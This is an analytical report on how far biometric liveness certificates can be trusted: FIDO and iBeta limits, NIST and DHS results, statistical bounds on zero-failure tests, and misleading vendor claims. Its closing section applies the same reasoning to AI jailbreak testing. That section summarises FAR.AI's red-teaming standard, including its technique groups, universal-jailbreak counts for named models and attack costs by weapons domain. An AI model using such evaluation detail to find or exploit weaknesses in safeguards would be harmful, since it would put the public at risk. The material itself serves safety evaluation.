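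Adding attacks that the product already stops lowers the pooled rate further. If the laboratory had used 14 species, as FIDO requires, and every attack with the additional eight had failed, the same 30 successes would give a pooled rate of 1.4%, even though the paper mask would work as often as before. ISO/IEC (2024) raised the recommended minimum from three species to six in its testing standard for mobile devices. Testing more species gives a laboratory more chances to find a weakness, but it also makes a pooled rate more likely to hide one.

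FIDO's pooled limit is still useful because it catches products that are slightly weak against every species. A product that let through 10 of the 150 attacks from each species (6.7%) would be within the per-species limit. Over 14 species, it would let through 140 attacks, but FIDO allows at most 84.

Even the rate for a single species is an average over people. If a product in a FIDO test accepted one volunteer's mask all ten times and always rejected the masks of the other 14, its rate would be 10 in 150, and it would pass even though that one volunteer would have no protection against that kind of mask.

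An average can also hide high error rates for some groups of legitimate users. The FIDO Alliance has an optional test that requires FRR to stay below 6% in each of several groups defined by age, gender and skin tone. It needs 245 volunteers, many more than the basic certificate does. Ngan and colleagues compared BPCER across groups defined by race and sex. They saw no obvious trend against any particular group, but the differences varied from one algorithm to another, so a bank would need the figures for its own product.

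### What zero successes can support

If no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may still be above zero. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all N attacks fail is (1 − p)^N. The usual 95% upper confidence limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For large N, that value is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

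With 150 attempts, the limit is 3 ÷ 150, or 2%. So even if a system blocks every attempt with one species, a fake of that species could still work once in every 50 tries. Pooling 900 attempts across species lowers the limit to 0.33%, but that figure applies only to an attacker who picks species in the same proportions as the laboratory did.

The FIDO Alliance uses 80% confidence for its FAR and FRR tests, which changes the formula to 1.61/N. For 150 attacks without a success, this would give an upper bound of 1.1% instead of 2%. The evidence is the same, and the bound is lower only because 80% confidence allows a greater chance that it is wrong.

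The assumption of independence is more of a problem. ISO/IEC points out that the uncertainty for a species depends on how many artefacts and how many individuals the laboratory used. Ten presentations of the same mask to the same camera will tend to have the same result. If they always did, FIDO's 150 attempts would amount to only 15 independent ones, and the 95% limit would rise to about 18%. The right limit is probably between 2% and 18%, but we can't tell where from the number of attempts alone.

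The calculation doesn't account for a more skilful tester either. ISO/IEC warns that another laboratory may get a higher or lower rate with the same species of fake, and that practice with the material can raise the rate. In ISO/IEC's view, an APCER above zero proves only that the attack can work. The exact percentage applies only to the tester, fakes and product in that test.

### FIDO's limits by level

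The FIDO Alliance applies these rates in two certification schemes, one for biometric components built into devices, such as fingerprint sensors, and one for face verification software of the kind the bank would buy. The table gives the limits in version 4.1 of the requirements.

| Scheme and level | People in FAR and FRR tests | FAR | FRR | IAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component, BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% per species |
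| Component, BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% per species |
| Component, BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% per species |
| Component, BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% per species |
| Face verification, Level 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% per species, 4% pooled |
| Face verification, Level 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 7%, or 5% if the reference face comes from a document's chip | 7% per species, 4% pooled |

The attack test is the same size at every level.

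(One passage of the requirements gives different FAR limits for components: 1% for BioLevels 1 and 1+, and 0.01% for BioLevels 2 and 2+. The table's limits fit the numbers of people better. A group of 25 yields only 300 different pairs, and with no errors in 300 comparisons FIDO's own formula supports a FAR of 0.54%, nowhere near 0.01%.)

A higher level does not always mean better protection against fakes. For face verification, the attack limits are the same at both levels, so Level 2 gives the bank stronger evidence that the software can tell ordinary people apart, but no additional evidence about masks. For components, BioLevel 2 has a stricter attack limit than BioLevel 1, and the plus sign marks stricter limits on FAR and FRR.

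FIDO also treats chance differently in the two kinds of test. To pass on FAR or FRR, a product must have the upper end of its 80% confidence interval below the limit, so a borderline result fails. For attacks, the laboratory compares only the observed rate with the limit. A product that lets through 10 of 150 attacks passes at 6.7%, although the true rate could be as high as about 11% at 95% confidence, even if the attempts were independent. FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limits so that they don't fail by bad luck. Most vendors probably do, but the rules don't require it.

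FIDO's limits have changed considerably. A January 2018 draft limited most attack species to a success rate below 20% but allowed the rest to succeed in almost half of attempts. FIDO lowered the limit to 7% in 2020 and added the 15% tier for components in 2021, so a pass is hard to interpret without knowing the limit and the year.

### NIST's 2023 evaluation, attack by attack

Developers submitted their algorithms to NIST in January and February 2023, so the results are a poor guide to today's products. They still show how much error rates can vary from one kind of attack to another.

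Ngan and colleagues used nine types of attack, and also used five of them to test for impersonation. They ran every algorithm on the same images, which they kept on NIST's own computers. The algorithms had to work from an existing picture or video, so they could not prompt the person to turn their head, flash coloured light at the face or use a special sensor, as some commercial products do. This made the comparison fair and repeatable, but it probably made detection harder than it is for those products.

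The next table gives the share of impersonation attacks that the algorithms missed in still images when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms.

| Attack | Images | Missed by the best algorithm | Missed by the tenth best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (name withheld) | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Type 3, flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% |
| Type 4 (name withheld) | 619 | 13% | 59% |
| Type 7 (name withheld) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
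| Type 8, photo on paper or a tablet | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Type 8, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |

The best algorithm differed from row to row. The algorithm stcon-001 missed none of the silicone masks, but at the same threshold it missed 72% of the Type 7 attacks. A bank that bought it for its record on masks would have been badly exposed to Type 7 attacks. In the evasion task, even the best algorithm missed 62% of the Type 4 attacks.

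A product can also run at only one threshold at a time. The algorithm cyberlink-002 could limit missed attacks to 1% while flagging 0.7% of genuine images if the attacks were silicone masks, 1.2% if they were Type 7, and 20.7% if they were Type 1 or Type 4. To limit misses to 1% for all four types at once, it would need the strictest of those thresholds and would flag 20.7% of genuine images. Separate rates can therefore make a product look better than it is unless they are all measured at the same threshold.

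The zeros in the table need the same caution as any other perfect score. Ngan and colleagues report stcon-001's miss rate on silicone masks as 0 ± 0. They estimated the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the results, but resampling results that contain no misses can never produce a miss. By the rule of three, 207 images without a miss give an upper limit of about 1.4% on the true miss rate, and the limit would be higher if the images show only a few different masks.

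Zooming in had a surprisingly large effect. The edge of the paper or tablet and the person's hands were usually visible in the ordinary photo attacks. Error rates rose for every algorithm when the picture was tight enough to leave them out. One from the French company Idemia went from missing none of the photos to missing 2.8%, and alice-001, which had also missed none, dropped out of the top ten. The detectors had probably learned to detect the edges and hands as well as the fake face. A fraudster can hold the photo closer to the camera, so a laboratory that always leaves the edges in view will overestimate how much protection the detectors provide.

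NIST originally planned to keep all attack types secret, so that developers would build broadly effective detectors instead of tuning them to the test. After seeing the results, it named the types that several developers' software detected well: photos, silicone masks and protective face masks. It published error rates for the other six without naming or describing them.

This policy avoids giving attackers a list of what works, although all the attacks were already public knowledge. It also makes the results less useful to buyers. A bank can see that detectors did badly on Type 4, but without the attack's name it can't tell whether the fraudsters it faces are likely to try it, so it can't connect the error rate to its threat model.

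### One certificate, line by line

The certificate that the FIDO Alliance (2024) issued to iProov, a British company, shows how much of this detail a buyer sees. It covers face verification by iProov Dynamic Liveness, a product used with passports and driving licences. The level is "Level 1, Reference Type 1", where Type 1 means that the product compares the selfie with a photo of the document, not with an image read from its chip.

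Three error rates follow:

- **FAR, 0.021%.** The limit at Level 1 is 1%. The result is also below the Level 2 limit of 0.033%, but that doesn't make it a Level 2 result, because Level 2 requires at least 100 people and a confidence interval that stays below the limit.
- **FRR, 0.14%.** The system rejected about one in 700 transactions by legitimate users, against a limit of 7%.
- **IAPAR, 0.00%.** No attack succeeded. One number is enough here, because if the total is zero, the rate for every species must be zero too. If the laboratory made the standard 150 attempts with each species, the rule of three still allows a true rate of up to 2% for any one of them.

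iProov (2024) describes the evaluation as at least 10,000 tests in which no attack got through. This is a strong result, particularly because the product also turned away few legitimate users. The standard programme includes only 2,100 attacks, so most of the tests were presumably something else, such as comparisons between ordinary users.

The certificate lists requirements version 4.0, which a buyer can look up in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024). Its face verification limits are the same as those in version 4.1. The certificate also lists policy version 1.4, probably by mistake, because FIDO added face verification to its policy in version 1.5 and its public list of certified products gives 1.5 for iProov.

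The laboratory, Ingenium Biometrics, completed its evaluation on 27 June 2024. FIDO approved the report and issued the certificate on 24 July. The certificate expires on 24 January 2028, three and a half years later. Under FIDO Alliance policy, a certificate lasts three years and then has a six-month grace period for retesting, so the printed expiry date may include the grace period.

The software will change during that time. After a significant update, the vendor must send FIDO an analysis of its impact, and FIDO decides whether the product needs another test. A bank that wants to check for itself needs the version number. The policy requires this number on the certificate, but iProov's certificate omits it. FIDO's public list gives it as 9.0.3.

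The certificate doesn't list the attack species or give a separate rate for each. This matters little for iProov, whose rate was zero, but more for other products on the list. Candour, a Finnish company, has an IAPAR of 1.76%, which matches 37 successes in 2,100 attempts. FIDO allows at most ten successes per species, so at least four species must have succeeded, and a buyer can't tell which. Northern Point Technology's entry gives 1.11% for the easier species, or about 10 successes in 900 attempts. Those successes could be spread over all six species, or they could all come from one that works 6.7% of the time. The laboratory's report contains the results for each species, but under FIDO's rules only the vendor may show it to a buyer.

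## How a certificate of limited scope misleads buyers

A buyer can draw a false conclusion from a test report that contains no errors. The laboratory writes a long report, the vendor reduces it to a headline, and a trade magazine shortens it again. The version that reaches a bank's purchasing committee may omit the limits of the test, leaving the committee to guess them. The wording that sellers and journalists use is public, but how buyers interpret it is mostly unrecorded, so the cases below can show how a false belief would arise but not how many people came to hold it.

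### Deepfakes and the wrong route

In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested products that detect presentation attacks. SC Media's *DHS ramps up fight against deepfake ID fraud* said the round "confronts threats like deepfakes, synthetic media" and the use of masks or digital displays. A careful reader could infer from the masks and displays that the fakes would be shown to the camera, but a hurried one would conclude that DHS was testing defences against all deepfakes, including those that an attacker injects behind the camera.

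A product's name can also mislead buyers about what a certificate covers. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sells software called TruValidate Anti-Deepfake Liveness. iBeta lists two letters for it from 2025, one for a partial Level 1 test in May and one for a Level 2 test in August. Both were presentation attack tests. iBeta did not offer injection tests until June 2026, so neither letter can be evidence about deepfakes that bypass the camera. TransUnion may have other evidence about those, but a buyer who sees "Anti-Deepfake" next to "Level 2" will naturally read Level 2 as a rating of the product's protection against deepfakes.

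Vendors understand the difference between presentation and injection attacks. Identy.io's product stopped every attack in the DHS tests, and the company announced the result in *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). Further down, the announcement calls injection the fast-growing threat and says that the company's software prevents it. That may be true, but a test of presentation attacks is no evidence for it. A reader who has just learned that no attack got through could easily miss the change of subject.

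### The USB drives of 2010

Buyers can make the same mistake about the parts of a single product. Around the start of 2010, it emerged that an attacker could access all the data on several brands of encrypted USB drive. Some of the drives had certificates under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the components that do the encrypting.

NIST, which issued the certificates, replied that the certified module was not at fault. In the statement quoted in Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010), its officials traced the problem to the software that authorises decryption. The manufacturer SanDisk (2009) agreed that the flaw was in the application running on the user's computer, not in the drive's hardware or firmware. So the certificate was probably accurate, but it did not show that the data on a lost drive was safe, because that also depended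 on the software, which the certificate did not cover.

Schneier (2010), in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, wrote that the problem was that hardly anyone knows what FIPS 140-2 means, so people assume a certified product must be secure. This is a security expert's impression, not a survey finding, but the press coverage gives it some support. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reported that all the affected drives had a Level 2 certificate, but according to Nextgov, several affected models from SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston had no FIPS certificate. If Nextgov is right, the magazine had treated the certificate as covering other products from the same makers.

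Kingston recalled its drives, and Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates. NIST said it was investigating whether to change its certification process, so it evidently did not think that pointing to the certificate's narrow scope was a complete answer.

### Windows 2000 and its well-behaved users

Other certificates depend on assumptions about the product's users. In October 2002, Microsoft (2002) announced that Windows 2000 had earned a Common Criteria certificate "for the broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system". The certificate was at Evaluation Assurance Level 4, on a scale of 1 to 7. The announcement lists several networking features that the evaluation covered, but not what the evaluation assumed about users or networks.

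Those assumptions were in the *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), the requirements that the evaluators checked Windows against. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection from accidents and casual attempts to break in, and explicitly excluded determined attacks by hostile, well-funded opponents. NSA also assumed that every other computer the system communicated with was under the same management, which rules out the open internet. A buyer would not have found a full threat model in the profile, because NSA derived the requirements from organisations' security policies and listed no threats.

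NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from the government programme that oversaw the evaluation, describes "a relatively benign environment" but warns that users may try to get around the security controls. People sometimes say that the evaluation assumed harmless users, which is therefore a slight overstatement. It did assume trustworthy administrators, computers in a controlled building and a single management for the whole network.

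The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro argued in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that an assurance level is useless to a buyer who doesn't know the requirements behind it. Suppose a buyer needs a program that paints the screen black. A vendor could build one that very reliably paints it red and get it evaluated at Level 4. The level indicates how much confidence a buyer can have that the product meets its requirements, whatever they are. NSA's profile called for only Level 3. By reaching Level 4, Microsoft gave buyers more reason to believe that Windows met the profile's requirements, but the assumptions about users and networks stayed the same.

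Shapiro was developing a rival operating system, and he understated what the evaluation involved. He wrote that a Level 4 evaluation need not examine the software, but NIAP reports that the evaluators installed Windows in five configurations, ran the developer's automated tests on each and wrote additional tests. He also conceded that no standard profile for operating systems was more complete, so Microsoft could hardly have chosen a more demanding one.

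### Borrowed authority

In face verification, ISO/IEC publishes the test method, NIST accredits the laboratory, and iBeta sets its own levels and pass marks. Vendors sometimes credit the best-known body with another's work. Incode, which sells identity verification software, passed iBeta's Level 3 in early 2026 and called it "the highest level of liveness assurance testing under ISO/IEC 30107-3". A buyer who concludes that ISO/IEC sets the levels will expect Level 3 to mean the same thing at every laboratory and won't expect that iBeta can change it.

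iBeta describes its results more narrowly. They indicate that the testing conforms to the standard's requirements for testing and reporting, which "does not translate to a certification of the vendor product". When a vendor calls its product "ISO 30107-3 compliant", then, the buyer learns mainly that a laboratory tested it in the prescribed way. The buyer still has to find out which attacks the laboratory used and how many it allowed to succeed.

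iBeta itself used the word "certification" until NIST's auditors corrected it in March 2019. Because it has since set a stricter limit on how often a product may turn away genuine users, an older "certification" from iBeta may be slightly weaker evidence than a newer confirmation letter, although the word is stronger.

The word "certification" is also still in use despite the correction. Incode writes of Level 3 "conformance" in one paragraph and Level 3 "certification" a few paragraphs later. A buyer who takes "certification" literally will assume that a scheme owner has reviewed the laboratory's report and will decide whether updated versions need another test. The FIDO Alliance does this for its certificates, but no scheme owner does it for iBeta's letters.

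Governments can lend their authority to a certified product without meaning to. Microsoft's announcement quoted the chair of the President's Critical Infrastructure Protection Board, who called the Windows certificate "a great step forward". Four days earlier, NIAP, a joint programme of NSA and NIST, had written in its report that the evaluation was not an endorsement by any US government agency. Someone who read only the announcement would probably have thought the government was endorsing Windows.

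### What two rounds of government tests found

DHS has run two large tests at the Maryland Test Facility in which outsiders scored face liveness products. The results give some idea of how much protection a buyer gets from products that all claim to detect fakes.

The first was the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD). DHS selected six active systems and 15 passive ones, recruited about 660 volunteers and made more than 1,200 attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* explains that DHS tested the active systems on people in live sessions and the passive ones on images it had already collected.

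Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. Against photos on a screen or on paper, which are among the cheapest attacks, the median error rate was 2%, but one system let 88% of them through. A bank that assumed all liveness products could stop a printed photo would have been badly wrong about that system.

DHS anonymised the systems, so outsiders can't tell whether the one that missed 88% had a certificate or a laboratory's letter. Its result is evidence about the range of products on the market, but can't be counted as a case of a certificate misleading anyone.

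The second round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, took place in 2025, and vendors were publicising their results by March 2026. DHS set thresholds and more demanding goals for several measures. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports how many systems met them.

| Type of system | Systems tested | Met the threshold or goal for missed attacks | Met the threshold or goal for rejected genuine users |
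|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Passive | 12 | 1 | 8 |

Most passive systems rejected few genuine users but missed too many attacks. Vendors may have chosen their operating points to avoid annoying customers, though the systems may also just be poor at detecting fakes. The one passive system that met both thresholds, from the US company Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, so a passive system can do well on both measures.

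A system that missed the attack threshold may have been weak against only some attacks. According to Incode, DHS published each system's error rate for the worst subtype of attack in its worst class, so a system that stopped three subtypes completely but let through 13% of a fourth would be listed at 13%. That worst-case rate is a much better guide for the bank than a pooled rate.

The rally also supplied a real example of a product that blocked difficult attacks better than easy ones. DHS sorted attacks into classes A, B and C, with C the most demanding. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports the vendor Aware's statement that its passive system blocked every class C attack. The same system failed to meet the threshold for attacks, so the attacks that got through must have come from the easier classes. A buyer who heard only about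 class C would probably have assumed that the system also blocked simple photos. For its active system, Aware cited a perfect record on classes A and B. In both cases, the company named only the classes in which no attack had got through.

Vendors could also decide whether to reveal which system was theirs. At least five companies have done so, covering seven of the 18 systems. The active system that came last in every category remains anonymous. Taken together, press releases about the rally therefore make the results look better than they were, even if each is accurate. A bank can partly correct for this by asking participating vendors for their systems' numbers in the published tables.

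### The error rate that vendors advertise less

iBeta allows a product to reject up to 15% of genuine presentations at Levels 1 and 2, and up to 10% at Level 3. If iBeta meets its target of 50 genuine presentations for each of six attack species, a Level 1 product could reject 45 of the 300 and still pass, provided none of the 900 attacks succeeded. At that rate, a bank with 10,000 genuine applicants would turn away 1,500 of them at the first attempt. Many would get through on a second try, but some would give up or call the bank.

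iBeta prints this limit in its public list of letters, where a reader in a hurry might mistake it for the product's score. The list doesn't include the rate that iBeta actually measured. Some products do far better than the limit, and a buyer can't pick them out from the list.

Real products do come close to 15%. In the first DHS demonstration, the median active system rejected 15% of genuine users and the worst rejected 59%, while the DHS target was 1%. Biometric Update reports that error rates for active systems also varied with age, at 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those 46 and over. A laboratory that tested mostly young volunteers could pass a product that rejected a fifth of the bank's older customers.

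Two sets of results for Identy.io illustrate this. In iBeta's Level 1 and 2 tests, its technology let through no attacks and rejected no genuine users. In the rally, it was the only one of 18 systems to let through no attacks, but Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that it rejected 6% of genuine users, above the 5% threshold.

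The difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the true rate were 6% and every presentation were independent, the probability of no rejections in 300 presentations would be 0.94^300, or about one in 100 million. Presentations by the same few volunteers aren't independent, so the real probability is higher. But the two tests probably also differed in the people, the phones or the software version. Either way, the bank shouldn't expect no rejections among its own customers based on the iBeta result.

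Identy.io did publish the second number. Its announcement gives 3.4% for Android phones and puts the iPhone rate one percentage point above the threshold. These figures appear below a headline about attacks, speed and satisfaction, in the middle of a paragraph where the company argues that security had not come at the expense of convenience. That is ordinary marketing, and the iPhone rate of 6% was still the third-lowest among the six active systems. But a buyer who read only the headline would have missed the only measure on which the product fell short.

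Incode was less forthcoming. It reports that its active system met three of the four thresholds in the rally, without naming the fourth. It must have missed the threshold for genuine users, because only Idemia's and Aware's active systems met that one. For its passive system, Incode highlights the second-lowest rate of missed attacks among the 12. This is true, but Incode doesn't mention that only the system with the lowest rate met the DHS threshold.

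One wrong word can make an error rate for legitimate users look like one for fraudsters. In a separate part of the rally, DHS tested software that checks identity documents. Incode summarises its result there as the "lowest document fraud rate (DFRR)". DFRR stands for document false rejection rate, the share of genuine documents that the software rejects. Incode's was an excellent 0.6%, but Biometric Update reports that the same software accepted 13.79% of the fake documents, too many to meet the threshold. The label may be a slip, but a bank worried about forged documents would still have read it as evidence that the software was good at catching them.

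### Versions, phones and partial tests

iBeta's letters identify the exact software version and device, but vendors tend to advertise the product's name alone. Serasa Experian's liveness software passed Level 2 on iPhones in January 2025 and on Android phones in March. Between those dates, "Serasa has passed Level 2" was true, but it would have misled a bank whose customers mostly used Android.

The device can greatly affect the results. In its first demonstration, DHS found that both kinds of error varied significantly between phones. In a milder example from the rally, Identy.io's software rejected almost twice as many genuine users on iPhones as on Android phones.

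A certified version can also become outdated. Microsoft's Face Liveness passed Levels 1 and 2 in mid-2023 in a version with "preview" in its number. iBeta lists no further letter for it until April 2025, when a newer version had a "partial test" at both levels. Yoti, VU Security, Olimpia IT and TransUnion also have letters for partial tests. All of these companies except TransUnion had earlier letters for what appears to be the same product, which suggests that iBeta retested only what had changed. That would be a sensible way to keep up with updates, but the list doesn't show what each partial test left out, so the buyer has to open the letter or ask.

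Frequent security updates make it hard to keep software both secure and within the scope of its certificate. NIAP's evaluation of Windows 2000 applied to the system with Service Pack 3 and one named fix. A buyer who installed the next security update was, strictly speaking, no longer running the evaluated product, but refusing the update would have been less safe.

Vendors can use the same fact to play down a result they dislike. Incode writes that the DHS rally tested a fixed configuration at one point in time and that the company has continued to improve its software since. That caution is reasonable, but it applies equally to iBeta's Level 3 test, which Incode presents as validation and in which it reports no errors of either kind. The Level 3 letter is for version 1.0 of a product called Deepsight, so it will become outdated too.

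### Is it enough to print the scope?

A laboratory could fairly reply that none of this is its fault. It records the version, the device and the method, so any buyer can look up the scope. Without tests of limited scope, buyers would have only the vendor's word, which would tell them even less.

From late 2018, IntelliVision advertised that no photo or video could fool its face recognition software, which was part of a home security system that people could unlock with their faces. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged in *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* that the company's testing was insufficient to support such an unqualified claim. The advertisement didn't specify the types of fake used in testing, the error rate or the software version, so customers had nothing to check. By contrast, anyone who reads that a product passed iBeta's Level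 2 test can at least find out how much time and money the testers had.

IntelliVision had also submitted its algorithms to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023, so it could truthfully have told customers that NIST had tested them. The company had claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC could check this claim against NIST's results because they were published and the test had a clear scope. The results helped the FTC show that the algorithms were not among the 100 best on one measure of accuracy.

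The Windows case also supports the reply. NSA's profile and NIAP's report were public, so Shapiro could quote the sentence that ruled out protection against determined attackers. He was already debating the profile's wording on a mailing list four days after Microsoft's announcement. Nobody could have used this method to correct a bare claim that Windows was "secure".

It took a specialist to work out the certificate's scope, and he thought the official wording would mislead people. NSA had described the profile as suitable for "a moderate level of risk". *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002) called "moderate" a very unfortunate choice of word. Shapiro thought the people who wrote Common Criteria documents slightly exaggerated the effectiveness of each level because they worried that assurance would seem impossibly difficult. If he was right, a buyer could have read the scope carefully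 and still come away with too much confidence.

The USB drives are a harder case for the reply. The boundary of the certified module was on record, so NIST could quickly say that its certificate had not been wrong. The record was less help to the drives' owners, who would have needed to know beforehand that the software on their computer was outside the boundary and that the security of their data depended on that software. iBeta similarly advises its readers to understand the test method in order to assess a product fully. A large bank can employ someone who understands the method, but the bank's customers can't.

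American law puts some of the burden on the seller. The FTC's settlement with IntelliVision became final in January 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reported. Under the terms in the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company may make claims about detecting fakes only if it has competent and reliable testing to support them. It must record the dates, methods and results of its tests, the number of people in the images and anything that contradicts the results. These records resemble a statement of scope, but the FTC's summary doesn't mention a duty to give them to buyers.

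In a separate statement on the IntelliVision settlement, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson argued that a seller who uses an ambiguous term must be able to substantiate every reasonable interpretation of it. This was one commissioner's opinion, and it concerned the company's claim of "zero gender or racial bias". If the same principle applied to "tested against deepfakes", a vendor with only a presentation attack test would struggle to substantiate the claim, because a reasonable customer could take it to include injection attacks. A full description of the test in the laboratory's letter might not protect the vendor if the advertisement left it out.

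Printing the scope is most effective at preventing confusion over versions, since a buyer can compare two version numbers without understanding biometrics. It helps buyers notice the error rate only if the document includes the measured rate, as FIDO's certificates do and iBeta's public list does not. It is less effective at alerting buyers to untested attack routes, because laboratories mostly record the attacks they tried. NSA's profile did name the attackers it was not meant for. iBeta's list has columns for the vendor, level, product and version, but none for untested attacks, so a buyer who has never heard of injection would have no reason to ask about it.

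## Testing AI safeguards by attack class

Some evaluations of AI safeguards are much like biometric tests. The testers work from a list of attacks, count how many succeed in each area of harm, and occasionally report how many ordinary requests the same safeguards block. Few evaluations do all of this. The counts are also less reliable than counts of masks that fool a biometric system, because someone has to decide whether an AI model's answer was harmful.

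### Translating the measures

Most of the attacks in these tests are jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging a request so that the model answers when its safeguards should stop it. The table pairs the biometric measures with their closest equivalents in AI safeguard testing. The pairings are an interpretation and don't come from any standard.

| Biometric test | AI safeguard test | Where the match is imperfect |
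|---|---|---|
| Attack species | Class of misuse attempt | A class combines a technique with a kind of harm |
| APCER or IAPAR for one species | Attack success rate within one class | Someone must judge whether the answer was harmful |
| BPCER | Over-refusal rate | The tester may not know which requests were legitimate |
| Operating point | Thresholds of the filters and settings of the model | A product may have several filters, each with its own threshold |
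| Attack level | Time, skill, money and access that the testers have | Automated tools can replace much of the time and skill |

The closest biometric equivalent of a misuse class is the "attack type" in the CEN-based draft for injection testing, which combines one way into the system with one kind of false data. A jailbreak similarly combines a technique, such as role-play, with a goal, such as help with hacking. The same technique may work for hacking but fail for biological weapons, where the developer may have added stronger filters, so the two combinations need separate rates.

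An attack success rate usually measures the whole product, which makes it more like IAPAR than APCER. A disguised request might get past a filter, but the model might still refuse it or give a useless answer. The attack then fails despite the filter's error, just as a mask can pass the liveness check but fail the face comparison.

The biggest difference between biometric and AI testing is in deciding whether an attack succeeded. Both kinds of tester know which inputs are attacks, and a biometric product's decision to accept or reject a mask is on record. But an AI model may answer half of a request, give instructions that don't work, or write something that only sounds dangerous. A person or another AI model, called the judge, has to read the answer and decide whether the attack succeeded. The attack success rate therefore includes the judge's errors as well as those of the safeguards.

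### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has published the closest thing to a biometric test for AI safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) defines version 1.0 of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards and reports how well leading models met it in June and July 2026.

The standard covers five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The attacks come from a set of 67 techniques, which FAR.AI mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. They fall into four groups:

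- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request
- 21 additions that make a core strategy more persuasive
- 17 transformations, which change the form of the text
- 6 follow-up messages

Testers combine techniques from these groups. FAR.AI ran 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced tester had put together by hand.

A model meets the standard if no known or easily found combination can reliably get it to help with harmful requests. Timm and colleagues count a combination as reliable, or "universal", if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain. Half of those requests are technical questions with no obvious innocent use, and the other half are openly malicious. To save money, the testers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Only those that worked on at least half went on to a second round of 24 requests, and then to the full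 set.

The 75% bar would be far too lenient for a bank's fake detector, but it makes some sense for jailbreaks because someone building a weapon needs a method that keeps working. *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies's December 2025 talk about testing at Britain's AISI, describes universal jailbreaks as ones that help users through harmful processes requiring many exchanges with the model. Even so, an attack that worked on 70% of requests in every domain would be very useful to someone building a weapon, and it would not count against the model.

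A model falls short of the standard if it has even one universal jailbreak in one domain, no matter how good its results are in other domains.

The table shows results for each company's newest model. The costs are FAR.AI's estimates of what an attacker with its toolkit would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

| | Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
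|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost, chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cost, biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cost, radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cost, explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
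| Cost, cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The gap between the models is too large to be an artifact of the method. FAR.AI varied the assumptions behind its cost estimates and got different dollar amounts but the same ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, also had no universal jailbreaks.

The zeros need the same caution as a perfect score in a biometric test. FAR.AI itself uses the rule of three to calculate the $14,200 figure. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still work. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be about 300,000 working jailbreaks. For this figure, FAR.AI also assumes that the attacker searches at random. It left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because they are expensive to run, but it notes that they can be particularly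 effective against the strongest safeguards.

The scoring adds further uncertainty. FAR.AI had an AI judge score each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and staff checked 600 of the verdicts by hand. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. In biology, it missed a third of the successful attacks. If that rate is accurate, a biological jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67%, which is below the threshold.

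The problem is probably smaller than that. For the two weaker models, FAR.AI hand-checked equal numbers of answers that the judge had passed and failed, which could exaggerate how often the judge misses successes by a very strong attack. The same judge also confirmed ten universal biological jailbreaks in an older model, Grok 4.3. Filters could also explain the zeros in biology, because they blocked at least 80% of undisguised biological requests to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro before the model could answer. The hand check is more reassuring for Anthropic and OpenAI, because the reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 answers from earlier versions of their models.

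Timm and colleagues list other limits. They tested the models only in conversation, not as agents that use tools. They checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Outside experts also disagreed about some of the chemical and explosives requests, which can have legitimate uses.

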